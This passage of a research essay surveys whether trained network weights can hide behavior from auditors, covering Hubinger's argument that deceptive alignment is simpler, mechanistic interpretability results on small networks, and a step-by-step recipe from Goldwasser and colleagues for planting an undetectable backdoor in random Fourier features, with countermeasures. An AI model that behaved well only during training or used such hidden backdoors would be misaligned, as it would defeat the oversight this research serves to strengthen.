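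Suppose a part fails with a small probability $q$ and the loss is about $q^2$. A single copy then has a coefficient of 1/2. Three copies with a perfect majority vote fail with probability about $q_1q_2 + q_1q_3 + q_2q_3$, which gives a coefficient of 3/4. This is half the 3/2 for three parts that must all work, but it is still higher than the coefficient for a single copy, so simple repetition does not give a complicated implementation more volume than a plain one.

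Better error-correcting codes might give an obfuscated program a lower bound than a plain one. If an obfuscated program had a million entries and tolerated any 10,000 errors among them, its bound would be about 50, well below the 500 of a plain program with 1,000 fragile parts. But this calculation leaves out the machinery that corrects the errors, and Murfet and Troiani point out that protecting it is a further problem. They also note that the bound doesn't cover every kind of error, because no later step can correct a mistake in the program's last step. They find that the geometry depends on the choice of simulator, much as description length depends on the programming language. Their results concern Bayesian inference over programs, so they don't establish that SGD would find such a code. The volume argument is strong against fragile obfuscation but much less certain when the obfuscation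 is robust to errors.

### Simple goals in complicated weights

Claims about what an AI system is trying to achieve can also confuse an algorithm with its weights. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger defines simplicity as the length of the code needed to write the algorithm that a model's weights implement. Hubinger pictures this code as a world model, an optimization procedure, and a goal. Every model that does well in a demanding training environment needs the first two, so comparing the simplicity of such models means comparing their goals.

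A model that has internalized its developers' intended goal must specify that whole goal. A deceptive model can have any long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, and infer while running that it should behave well during training. Hubinger concludes that simplicity favors the deceptive model when the intended goal is complex, although the extra reasoning makes it slower. If that is right, the weights need not store a plan to deceive, because the model would derive the plan each time it runs.

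Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls this measure rewriting simplicity and doubts that it is well defined. Like description length, it depends on the programming language. It also seems to assume that the network implements something more abstract than itself, since otherwise the rewritten code would just reproduce the network. An obfuscated network may implement a short, plain program that no efficient reader can recover from the weights. The network would then count as simple by this measure, but knowing that would not help an auditor.

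Carlsmith's alternative is parameter simplicity, roughly the number of weights a network uses to encode its algorithm. This is vaguer, and Carlsmith leaves open how to measure it, but it is plausibly connected to training because an algorithm that needs fewer weights frees the others for tasks that improve performance. This is also a reason to expect training to avoid obfuscated implementations, at least in networks that are short of capacity. Carlsmith is less sure that SGD favors simplicity for any other reason. He suspects that one theoretical argument for it is circular, because if "simple" just means easy to specify given the distribution of random weights, then simple functions are likely by definition. The experiments with Lempel-Ziv complexity avoid this circularity by measuring complexity independently of that distribution, but they measure the complexity of functions, not of the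 weights that implement them.

Parameter simplicity may make a goal harder to find. Carlsmith supposes that a model has $2^{50}$ concepts, about a quadrillion, any of which could serve as its goal. A 50-bit label can pick out any one of them. At one weight per bit, replacing a typical goal with the simplest one saves at most about 50 weights out of a trillion. If goals work like labels, a benign goal and a dangerous one could differ by only about that many weights in otherwise identical networks. If the goal is instead spread across a messy set of habits and rules of thumb, which Carlsmith also considers plausible, there may be no label to find.

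Nora Belrose, who co-wrote the work on local volume, raised a more fundamental objection in an exchange with Hubinger, arguing that reasoning about short programs for Turing machines doesn't transfer to neural networks and that an incorrect formalism is worse than none. Hubinger replied that formal arguments at least prevent logical slips, but agreed that applying such theory to real systems is difficult and that experiments are a better guide. The literature Belrose considers rigorous is about spectral bias, the tendency to learn slowly varying functions first. That literature doesn't assign frequencies to goals, so it doesn't support inferring that networks favor goals that are short to write down from their preference for smooth functions. It also doesn't rank different implementations of the same function.

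The argument from simplicity bias therefore has to rest on biases over weights, not on premise 1. These biases disfavor large implementations with many fragile parts. Known methods of cryptographic obfuscation produce such implementations, but a network can be tangled without being one. So the biases give some reason to expect that training won't produce cryptographic obfuscation, but much less reason to expect that anyone could read a trained network's weights.

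## What reverse-engineering of small trained networks has found

Biases over weights only suggest which implementations training should prefer. To see which ones training produces, researchers train a network on a task with a known solution and then work out from the weights how the network solves it. This research, called mechanistic interpretability, has produced detailed accounts of a few small networks but has so far failed on others with only a few hundred weights.

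### Addition on a circle

Addition modulo 113 works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so the sum of 50 and 80 wraps around from 130 to 17. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with more than 200,000 weights to do this addition, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network first memorized those pairs and got most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

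A Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, revealed a pattern in the weights. Only a handful of frequencies had any significant strength, and the network used five of them, $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, its algorithm for adding $a$ and $b$ is:

1. Turn each number into an angle, by looking up $\cos(w_k a)$, $\sin(w_k a)$, $\cos(w_k b)$ and $\sin(w_k b)$.
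2. Add the angles, by multiplying these values together in pairs. The cosine of the summed angle $w_k(a+b)$, for example, is the product of the two cosines minus the product of the two sines, and a similar rule gives its sine.
3. Give each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which equals 1 only if $c$ is correct.
4. Add up the scores for the five frequencies and pick the answer with the highest total.

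One frequency would be enough in exact arithmetic, but the margin would be tiny. For 50 + 80, the correct answer, 17, scores 1 at frequency 14, while the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998. With all five frequencies weighted equally, 17 scores 5 and 25 scores about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by altering the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output scores made the loss much worse, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest was slightly harmful noise. Of the 512 units in the network's main hidden layer, 433 closely matched a simple formula with a single frequency, and replacing them with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%. The account does not cover the other 79 units or about 5% of the variation in the output scores.

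Weight decay seems to have produced the clean result. The circular algorithm formed gradually while accuracy on new pairs was still low. Accuracy jumped only when weight decay removed the memorized answers, which needed larger weights. Without weight decay or another form of regularization, the networks never generalized on this task.

### The same task, different algorithms

This algorithm needs the network to multiply, which attention makes possible. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call it the Clock and found an alternative, the Pizza, in networks whose attention they had fixed at a constant value. These networks add modulo 59. They also place the numbers on a circle, but then take the midpoint between the points for $a$ and $b$, which is

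$$\cos\!\Big(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\Big)\Big(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

The first factor only moves the midpoint along a line through the circle's center, and the line's direction depends only on $a+b$. On a clock face, 6 + 7 and 10 + 3 both come to 1 o'clock, so both midpoints lie on the same line. Finding the right line takes absolute values, which ReLU units can compute, rather than products.

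The Pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers sit opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the center, and so do 2 and 8, although their sums differ. The networks use several circles, with the numbers in different orders, to get around this. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a Pizza network, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%.

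A simple test separates the two algorithms. In a Pizza network, nudging the point for $a$ changes an output score in almost the same way as nudging the point for $b$. The similarity averaged 99% in a typical Pizza network and 33% in a typical Clock network. Both networks get every sum right, so they are equivalent as programs that return only the final answer. A few gradient calculations are enough to tell the trained networks apart, but no efficient test could do so if someone had made them the same size and applied iO.

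Even for addition, these two published explanations fit only a minority of the networks in the study. Of the one-layer networks that learned the task, 34% had clearly circular arrangements of numbers, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left a detailed analysis of these networks for later.

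### Shorter proofs through understanding

A plausible explanation of a network can leave out something important. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested explanations by turning them into mathematical proofs that a network is accurate. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this as a way to judge any mechanistic explanation, however researchers found it.

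Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-layer, attention-only transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. The networks put about 3.4 times as much attention on a number as on the next smaller one, then copy the numbers they attend to, so the largest number usually dominates.

Each proof combines a calculation on the weights, which makes up nearly all of its length, with a theorem that the result never exceeds the network's true accuracy. Checking all 16.8 million inputs gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. A much shorter proof splits the network into its attention scores, its copying step and a direct path around both. It then needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers, because a network of this type that gets all the relevant ones right must also get sequences mixing more numbers right.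 Still shorter proofs use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. They group all sufficiently small numbers together and use the worst case for the group.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% | $2^{30}$ |
| Check sequences with up to three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
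| Lump small numbers together | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| Also simplify the attention scores as far as possible | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% | $2^{12}$ |

The last column counts the free parameters needed to describe the network's behavior, assuming the explanation is right about its structure. Proofs that use more understanding of the network leave fewer free parameters and take less computation, but they give weaker guarantees because the explanation doesn't match the network exactly. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantees were stronger for networks that fit the explanation more closely.

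Gross and colleagues couldn't shorten the proof for two parts of the network. One was the copying step, apparently because they didn't understand how its matrices produce copying. They could only multiply the matrices out and look at the result.

The other obstacle was noise. The attention scores come from several matrices multiplied together, and the product is almost perfectly simple, with one component about 620 times as strong as the next. But if a proof simplifies each matrix separately and assumes the small errors combine in the worst possible way, its bound on the total error is orders of magnitude too large and the guarantee is worthless. The errors don't combine that way, but Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why they don't.

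### Counting unexplained bits

ARC, which funded this research, concluded that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* objects that a proof has to rule out every accidental interaction between parts of a network, and it is notoriously hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of pi are zeros, but one tenth is the obvious estimate. ARC wants explanations that likewise assume no structure except what someone has pointed out, and that change if someone finds more. An estimate of this kind for the largest-of-four network came much closer to its true accuracy than the proofs did.

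Without proofs, there has to be another way to tell good explanations from bad ones. ARC uses surprise accounting, which measures in bits how surprising a behavior remains once an explanation is available:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

The first term counts the coincidences the explanation relies on, and the second measures how unlikely the behavior still is if the explanation is right.

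ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs and always outputs TRUE. With no explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs had an even chance of giving FALSE, so each result takes 1 bit and the total is 256 bits. Specifying that the last gate is an OR adds 1 bit, because it could have been an AND. But an OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so each of the 256 results now takes only $\log_2(4/3) \approx 0.415$ bits, and the total falls to about 107 bits.

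The circuit's two halves are also related. Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa, and the NOT gates follow a matching pattern. The bottom half therefore always gives the opposite answer to the top half, so one of them must be TRUE. This explanation relies on 7 coincidences among the AND and OR gates and 15 among the NOT gates, plus the final OR. It leaves nothing else to explain, so the total is 23 bits.

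ARC decides whether 23 bits is low enough by comparing it with the amount of selection that went into producing the behavior. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. For a trained network, the selection can't exceed the number of bits in its weights.

A high total shows only that nobody has found a good explanation yet. Suppose a designer built a similar circuit with 128 inputs that always outputs TRUE, then obfuscated it with iO. If one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm could tell it from an equally large obfuscated circuit that outputs FALSE on a single secret input. The designer could explain in a few lines why the output is always TRUE, but nobody could work out that explanation from the obfuscated code.

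### Networks with fewer than 1,500 weights

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, published in January 2026 as a challenge to interpretability researchers. The networks ARC has studied most take in a list of numbers one at a time, then output the position of the second largest. Explaining such a network means estimating its accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running it on examples.

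The smallest network discussed has 10 weights, handles lists of two numbers and makes a mistake on about one list in 13,000. Its answer depends on whether $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$ is positive, where $x_0$ and $x_1$ are the inputs and the positive coefficients $a_0$ and $a_1$ differ between six regions of the plane. The signs of the weights and the rough sizes of four of them determine this layout, and specifying them takes 14 bits. In four regions the network is correct as long as a particular one of the two coefficients is larger, which adds 4 bits. In the other two, the coefficients have to be almost equal, and they match to within 1 part in 2,048, which adds 11 bits per region. The total is 40 bits. ARC considers this about as much selection as training needed to apply, so it counts the network as fully understood.

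The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so checking them one by one soon becomes impractical. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights and handles lists of three. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks for this network.

The next network ARC studied in depth has 432 weights and 16 hidden units, and finds the second largest of ten numbers 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out roughly what five of the units do. One tracks the largest number seen before the latest input, and another tracks how far the latest input exceeds that number. For the list 3, 1, 5, these two units would hold about 3 and 2. A third tracks how far the latest input falls short of the largest number so far, and the other two track the same gap with one recent number left out of the maximum. ARC extended this idea to design a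 network by hand with 22 hidden units and 99% accuracy.

But the trained network doesn't closely match the handmade design. Most of its other 11 units have dense connections, and ARC found no counterparts in the handmade version for most of the network's units. The approximation errors also grow for the more complicated units. As a result, no method of estimating the network's accuracy from its weights is yet as good as running it on random lists for the same amount of computation. That standard is demanding because 10,000 random lists are enough to measure the accuracy to about 0.2 percentage points. ARC is also working on weight-based estimates for networks with random weights.

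Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director and one of the researchers behind its backdoor theorem, said in 2026 that explaining the AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone" for the organization. A network with 432 weights remains unexplained even though Nanda and colleagues described one with more than 200,000, partly because the standards differ. The account of modular addition identifies the algorithm and passes tests in which researchers remove parts of the network, but it doesn't calculate the accuracy from the weights. Modular addition also has an exact symmetry that suits Fourier analysis, while finding the second largest number has nothing comparable.

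### How far this extends to language models

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to be easier to understand. The models learned from Python code, and after every training step the researchers set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers then searched for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could still do the task. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models with the same overall performance.

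One circuit with 9 connections determines whether a string of text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. An early unit detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first unit's output to find the opening mark, then copies the second unit's output.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and checks whether the average is high enough. A long list should dilute the average and cause errors. The model did fail on long nested lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting an unexpected failure is much stronger evidence for an explanation than fitting behavior researchers have already seen.

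Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, spending about a day on each. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, so the method won't produce readable frontier models. The result is also weak evidence about ordinary training, since the researchers forced the weights to be sparse. If anything, the larger circuits in ordinary models suggest that training doesn't produce compact circuits by itself.

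Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, measured this difference one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and asked a language model to write a short rule for when the weight matters. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text and keep working on new text. In one of the sparse models that Gao and colleagues trained, 15% of nonzero weights had a rule that passed, as did 9.6% in another sparse model. The share was only 1.5% in an ordinary model with the same design as the second, and 0.4% in Pythia 70M, an ordinary language model with 70 million weights.

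A single weight is probably the wrong unit for explaining an ordinary model, so these figures don't mean that 99.6% of Pythia's computation is beyond explanation. Single weights would also have revealed little about modular addition before the Fourier transform was applied. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) look for better units by splitting a model's weight matrices into simple components, chosen so that only a small fraction matter for any given input. Goodfire, the company where part of the team works, reports that applying this method to a language model with 67 million weights revealed algorithms spread over several attention heads and made it possible to edit the model's behavior without further training. So far, the team has traced at least some aspects of the computation from input to output on a few prompts.

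The circuits that researchers find also depend partly on the method they use. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that the proportion of components shared by circuits for different tasks in the same language model varied with the method for identifying important components. With one method, two circuits shared only 11% to 31% of their combined components. None of these results establishes what percentage of a language model has been explained.

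### What a success or a failure proves

When researchers recover an algorithm from a network's weights and confirm it by experiment, as they have for networks that perform modular addition, they show that the algorithm was not cryptographically hidden in that network. This doesn't automatically cover everything else the network might do. Anyone can rule out a secret behavior in a modular addition network by trying all 12,769 inputs. A language model has far too many possible inputs to try them all, and a circuit explains only how the model handles one type of prompt. A backdoor like the one in ARC's theorem, which affects a single input, could be in parts of the model that the circuit leaves out.

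Failures are harder to interpret, because they can result from real computational hardness, poor methods or too little work. Several researchers have failed to explain the 432-weight network, and cryptographic obfuscation is almost certainly not the reason. At 16 bits per weight, the network holds fewer than 7,000 bits, while the file that Machina iO's software can produce for a 4-bit circuit takes up 50 gigabytes, nearly 60 million times as much. An auditor's failure to understand a much larger model is therefore little reason to suspect cryptographic obfuscation, though it doesn't rule it out.

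The strength of failed attempts as evidence of hardness also depends on how much effort went into them. Cryptographers trust a hardness assumption after decades of failed attacks on a precisely stated problem. ARC thinks interpretability researchers have put too little work into fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partially understanding very complex ones. Repeated failure to explain the networks in a fixed collection such as AlgZoo would eventually be better evidence. A proof that explaining such networks is as hard as some established cryptographic problem would be stronger still, but nobody has one for networks produced by ordinary training.

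The successes also don't show how common readable networks are. If one in seven trained networks were impossible to explain, a researcher who picked 20 at random would still have a nearly 5% chance of finding all of them explainable. And researchers don't pick at random. They choose tasks such as addition and finding the largest number because they already know good algorithms for them, and then often study the networks or circuits that look simplest. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable language models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Such models could still be opaque in the ordinary sense without being cryptographically obfuscated.

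## Randomness left over from initialization

Noise in the weights was one reason Gross and colleagues could not shorten their proofs about small transformers. Some of the noise in a trained network may be left over from initialization, because every network starts from random numbers. If a weight doesn't affect the loss, its gradient is zero, so gradient descent alone leaves it at its initial value. An auditor therefore needs to know how much of this randomness survives training and whether anything could hide in it.

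### How fast the starting weights decay

Weight decay removes the starting values at a predictable rate. With learning rate $\eta$, decay strength $\lambda$ and gradient $g_t$, one training step is

$$w_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w_t - \eta\,g_t.$$

After $K$ steps, the part of the weight that comes directly from its starting value $w_0$ is $(1-\eta\lambda)^K w_0$, or about $e^{-\eta\lambda K}w_0$. With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.0003, a weight decay $\lambda$ of 0.1 and 100,000 steps, $\eta\lambda K = 3$ and about 5% of the starting value is left. If the learning rate instead falls from 0.0003 to zero along a cosine curve, as it often does in practice, it averages half its peak and about 22% is left.

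The formula covers only the direct remnant of the starting weights, which also influence every later gradient. Without weight decay, this influence can last. In the earlier example of a unit with incoming weight $a$, outgoing weight $b$ and loss $(ab-1)^2$, gradient descent in very small steps never changes $a^2 - b^2$. Starting from $a = b = 2$, it ends at $a = b = 1$. Starting from $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, it ends near $a = 2.85$ and $b = 0.35$. Both results implement the same function with different weights.

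*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* measured this kind of influence by training image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from random weights at 25 different scales. With plain SGD at a low learning rate, the networks fitted at least 99.5% of the training images at every scale, but their test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 hardly narrowed this gap. Weight decay narrowed it once $\eta\lambda K$ was large enough. The gap was still 17.4 percentage points when $\eta\lambda K$ was about 0.9, and less than 1 point when it was 4.7.

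Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight, cut the gap to 4.3 points without weight decay. Nothing in that setup shrinks the individual starting weights, so a network's accuracy can stop depending on their scale while their values are still present.

In language models, the effect of initialization on behavior seems to fade during training. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) trained classifiers to tell apart the outputs of models that differed only in their starting weights. The starting weights had a prominent influence early in training, but it gradually weakened as the models saw up to a trillion tokens. A more targeted test may still detect the influence of initialization. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) proposes testing whether two trained models share a starting point by feeding random vectors to both and comparing which output dimensions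 respond most strongly.

All this changes if the weights barely move, a regime known as lazy learning. For small changes $\Delta$ to the starting weights $w_0$, the network's output is approximately

$$f(x; w_0 + \Delta) \approx f(x; w_0) + \nabla_w f(x; w_0)\cdot\Delta.$$

The random starting weights fix the features $\nabla_w f(x; w_0)$, and training only adjusts how much each feature contributes. Nearly all the initial randomness therefore survives training, and the network depends on it. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, produced this regime by multiplying a network's final scores by 15, so that tiny weight changes had large effects. The network reached 44% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 53% for the same network trained normally.

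### A random-looking bulk with outliers

Random matrix theory can help detect leftover randomness in trained weights through their singular values, which measure how much a matrix stretches inputs in particular directions. If a large $m \times n$ matrix, with $m \le n$, has independent random entries with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, nearly all its singular values lie between $\sigma(\sqrt n - \sqrt m)$ and $\sigma(\sqrt n + \sqrt m)$. Their distribution within this range follows the Marchenko-Pastur law. For a 1,024 by 4,096 matrix with $\sigma = 0.02$, the range is 0.64 to 1.92, so a singular value of 5 would be strong evidence that training produced it.

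Staats and colleagues recount that Martin and Mahoney (2021) applied this test to image-recognition networks, and that follow-up work suggested large outliers indicate well-trained matrices. Thamm and colleagues (2022) found that departures from the law show where a network has learned features. Trained matrices typically have a random-looking bulk plus some outliers.

Staats and colleagues found the same structure in three language models, BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B. The query matrices, which help determine what a transformer attends to, had clear outliers. The attention-output matrices, which process the result of attention, stayed much closer to the random law. The outliers' directions lined up with the main patterns of variation in each layer's inputs, while those in the bulk mostly didn't.

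If the bulk were only noise, removing it should do no harm. *Enhancing Accuracy in Deep Learning Using Random Matrix Theory* (2023) reports removing the small singular values below the random threshold without affecting accuracy. Staats and colleagues deleted one tenth of Pythia's singular values at a time. Deleting the largest tenth did the most damage, but in some feedforward matrices, deleting the smallest tenth did more damage than deleting a tenth from the middle. Many of these smallest values had dropped below the lower edge of the random range, so training had shaped them too.

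Small singular values also mattered more after fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task. The researchers fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning barely changed the final accuracy, but removing the smallest tenth afterward reduced accuracy sharply.

A network can depend even on random weights that training never changed. In another experiment, Staats and colleagues froze a network's first two layers at their random starting values and trained the rest. It reached 46% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for a network trained in full. They then removed singular values making up 80% of the total in those two layers of both networks. The fully trained network still reached 50% accuracy, but the one with frozen layers dropped to chance because its later layers had come to rely on fine details of the random ones.

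The test has limits as a search for hidden structure. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) calls its threshold approximate because trained weights aren't independent Gaussian numbers. More seriously, singular values contain no information about directions. Rotating a random matrix so that it sends a chosen input to a chosen output leaves every singular value unchanged. A bulk that fits the Marchenko-Pastur law could therefore come from random weights or from weights that someone has arranged.

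### A backdoor in tampered random numbers

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, showed how to arrange them. Their target is a learning method called random Fourier features, which uses a first layer of random weights and never trains it. From an input $x$ of $d$ numbers, the layer computes $m$ features of the form

$$\phi_i(x) = \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big).$$

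Here $g_i$ is a list of $d$ random numbers from a normal distribution, $b_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Training sets only the output weights $w_i$, and the network answers yes or no according to the sign of $\sum_i w_i\phi_i(x)$.

The attacker trains the network honestly on the client's data and tampers only with the random numbers:

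1. Choose a secret key $k$, a random vector with few nonzero entries. For $d = 10{,}000$, it could have 100 nonzero entries and a length of 20.
2. Draw each $g_i$ so that $\langle g_i, k\rangle$ is almost exactly a half-integer, such as −1.5, 0.5 or 3.5, and so that $g_i$ is ordinary normal noise in every direction perpendicular to $k$.
3. Train the output weights as usual.
4. To reverse the network's answer on any input $x$, submit $x + k$ instead.

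Suppose $\langle g_i, k\rangle = 3.5$. Adding the key to the input adds three and a half turns to the angle inside the cosine, which reverses the cosine's sign. The same happens to every feature, so the weighted sum changes sign and the answer flips. If the output weight vector has length 1, small deviations from half-integers add up to an error of at most $\sqrt m$ times the largest deviation. The proof assumes that the sum is never too close to zero, and the attacker makes the deviations too small to prevent the flip.

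The vectors $g_i$ lie in thin parallel layers perpendicular to the key, a pattern known as Gaussian pancakes. In the example the layers are 0.05 apart, while the whole cloud of points has a standard deviation of about 1. The layers would be obvious if the points were projected onto the direction of the key, but along nearly any other direction they blur into an ordinary cloud.

The hardness assumption is that no efficient algorithm can find out whether such layers exist. It comes from a problem called continuous learning with errors. A solver receives many pairs $(y, z)$, where $y$ is a vector of normal random numbers and $z$ lies between 0 and 1. Either $z$ is uniformly random, or

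$$z = \gamma\langle y, u\rangle + e \pmod 1$$

for a secret direction $u$, a known scale $\gamma$ and a small random error $e$. The solver has to tell which. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved that this is as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers expect that lattice problem to resist even quantum computers. Keeping only the vectors $y$ whose $z$ is close to one half produces the pancakes.

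The security proof is short. Anyone with samples from the honest or layered distribution can use them as the first layer and run the rest of the training. Honest samples produce an honest network, and layered samples produce a backdoored one. An efficient auditor who could tell the two networks apart, even with access to all the weights and training data, would therefore solve the lattice problem. However, the difficulty depends on the number of nonzero entries in the key, because the other coordinates are plain noise. The example with 100 nonzero entries would be only as hard as the 100-dimensional problem.

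The Marchenko-Pastur test fails to detect the backdoor, as the theory predicts. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) reports no outliers in backdoored weights, although the sizes tested may be too small to be cryptographically hard.

An auditor can stop the backdoor without finding it. The attack requires control of the random numbers, so a client can block it by supplying them. Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest averaging the network's output over many noisy copies of each input, which smooths out the key's effect if the noise is much larger than the key. ARC describes this as moving from static detection, which examines the model alone, to dynamic detection, which deals with each input as it arrives. An attacker who knows the noise level can respond with a larger key.

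Training the first layer would probably also disrupt the backdoor, though Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could make it persist. If weight decay shrank $g_i$ to 5% of its starting size, the 3.5 turns would become 0.175 turns, which doesn't reverse the cosine. A key 20 times as long would make up for the shrinking. But the learned changes would also alter each $\langle g_i, k\rangle$ by a different amount, and there is no reason for the totals to be half-integers.

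### What honest randomness contains

Honestly drawn weights almost certainly contain no key of this kind, so someone has to choose the key first and draw the weights to fit it. For honest weights and any fixed vector $k$ of length 20, $\langle g_i, k\rangle$ is normal with standard deviation 20, so its fractional part is close to uniform and has a 2% chance of lying within 0.01 of one half. The chance that this happens for all 10,000 features is $0.02^{10{,}000}$, or about $10^{-17{,}000}$. If each entry is rounded to the nearest thousandth, there are fewer than $10^{710}$ candidate keys with 100 nonzero entries. Even with a generous allowance for the rounding, the chance that any of them works is negligible.

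Honest weights can still hide other things. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) studies networks whose first layer is an untrained random matrix that compresses $n$ whole-number inputs into $m$ outputs. If every entry of an input vector $z$ is +1 or −1, each output is typically around $\sqrt n$ in size and is smaller than $\kappa\sqrt n$ with probability roughly $\kappa$. All $m$ outputs are this small with probability roughly $\kappa^m$. There are $2^n$ such vectors, so about $2^n\kappa^m$ of them should have all outputs this small, which is more than one if $\kappa$ is above $2^{-n/m}$.

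With 50 inputs for every output, the layer should therefore shrink some vectors to about $10^{-15}$ of the typical size. Adding one of them to an input changes every entry of the input but barely changes the layer's output. The best known efficient algorithm only finds vectors that shrink to about $\sqrt{m/n}$ of the typical size, which is 14% here, and under standard lattice assumptions no efficient algorithm can get close to the true minimum. But an attacker who picks $z$ first and then draws a matrix to fit it knows such a vector, and for large $n/m$ even an auditor with unlimited computing time can barely tell that matrix from one drawn honestly.

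This is a narrow counterexample to the idea that weights contain nothing cryptographically hidden unless someone deliberately hid it there. It requires that the first layer stay frozen and that the later layers not stretch or squeeze differences too much. The hidden vectors also have no effect until someone submits a matching pair of inputs. Gradient descent is no better at finding such pairs than any other efficient algorithm, so training can't build behavior around them.

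Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in the random Fourier features backdoor. Without the secret key, anyone can efficiently find inputs that fool the network more effectively than inputs made with the key. A backdoor can therefore be undetectable without being more powerful than an ordinary attack.

### Predicting a random network from its weights

A program can work out some of the behavior of a network with random weights without running it, even though such weights contain no algorithm to recover and so seem as unreadable as weights can be. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., 2026) shows this for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next. The task is to estimate the average of each output over normally distributed inputs, for one particular set of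 random weights. The usual method is to run the network on many random inputs and average the results.

The weights alone can be enough to calculate a single unit's average output. Suppose a ReLU unit has incoming weights 3 and 4 and no bias, and its two inputs are independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their weighted sum is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$, so the unit's average output is $5/\sqrt{2\pi}$, about 1.99.

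In later layers the inputs are no longer exactly normal or independent. The method, cumulant propagation, keeps track of this with cumulants, numbers that summarize a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order measure departures from a normal distribution and are zero if there are none. The algorithm works as follows:

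1. Start with the cumulants of the input distribution, and choose a maximum order $K$ to track.
2. At each weight matrix, calculate the new cumulants by multiplying the old ones by the weights. This step introduces no new error.
3. At each activation function, approximate the function by a series of polynomials, and use the first few terms to estimate the cumulants of the result.
4. At the last layer, read off the means.

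The third step works because different units in a wide layer are only weakly correlated. At width 256 the correlation is typically around 1/16, so its higher powers soon become negligible. A unit's correlation with itself is 1, and so are its powers, so the algorithm has to handle those terms separately. When Wu and colleagues left out this correction and a related one, widening the network no longer reduced the error.

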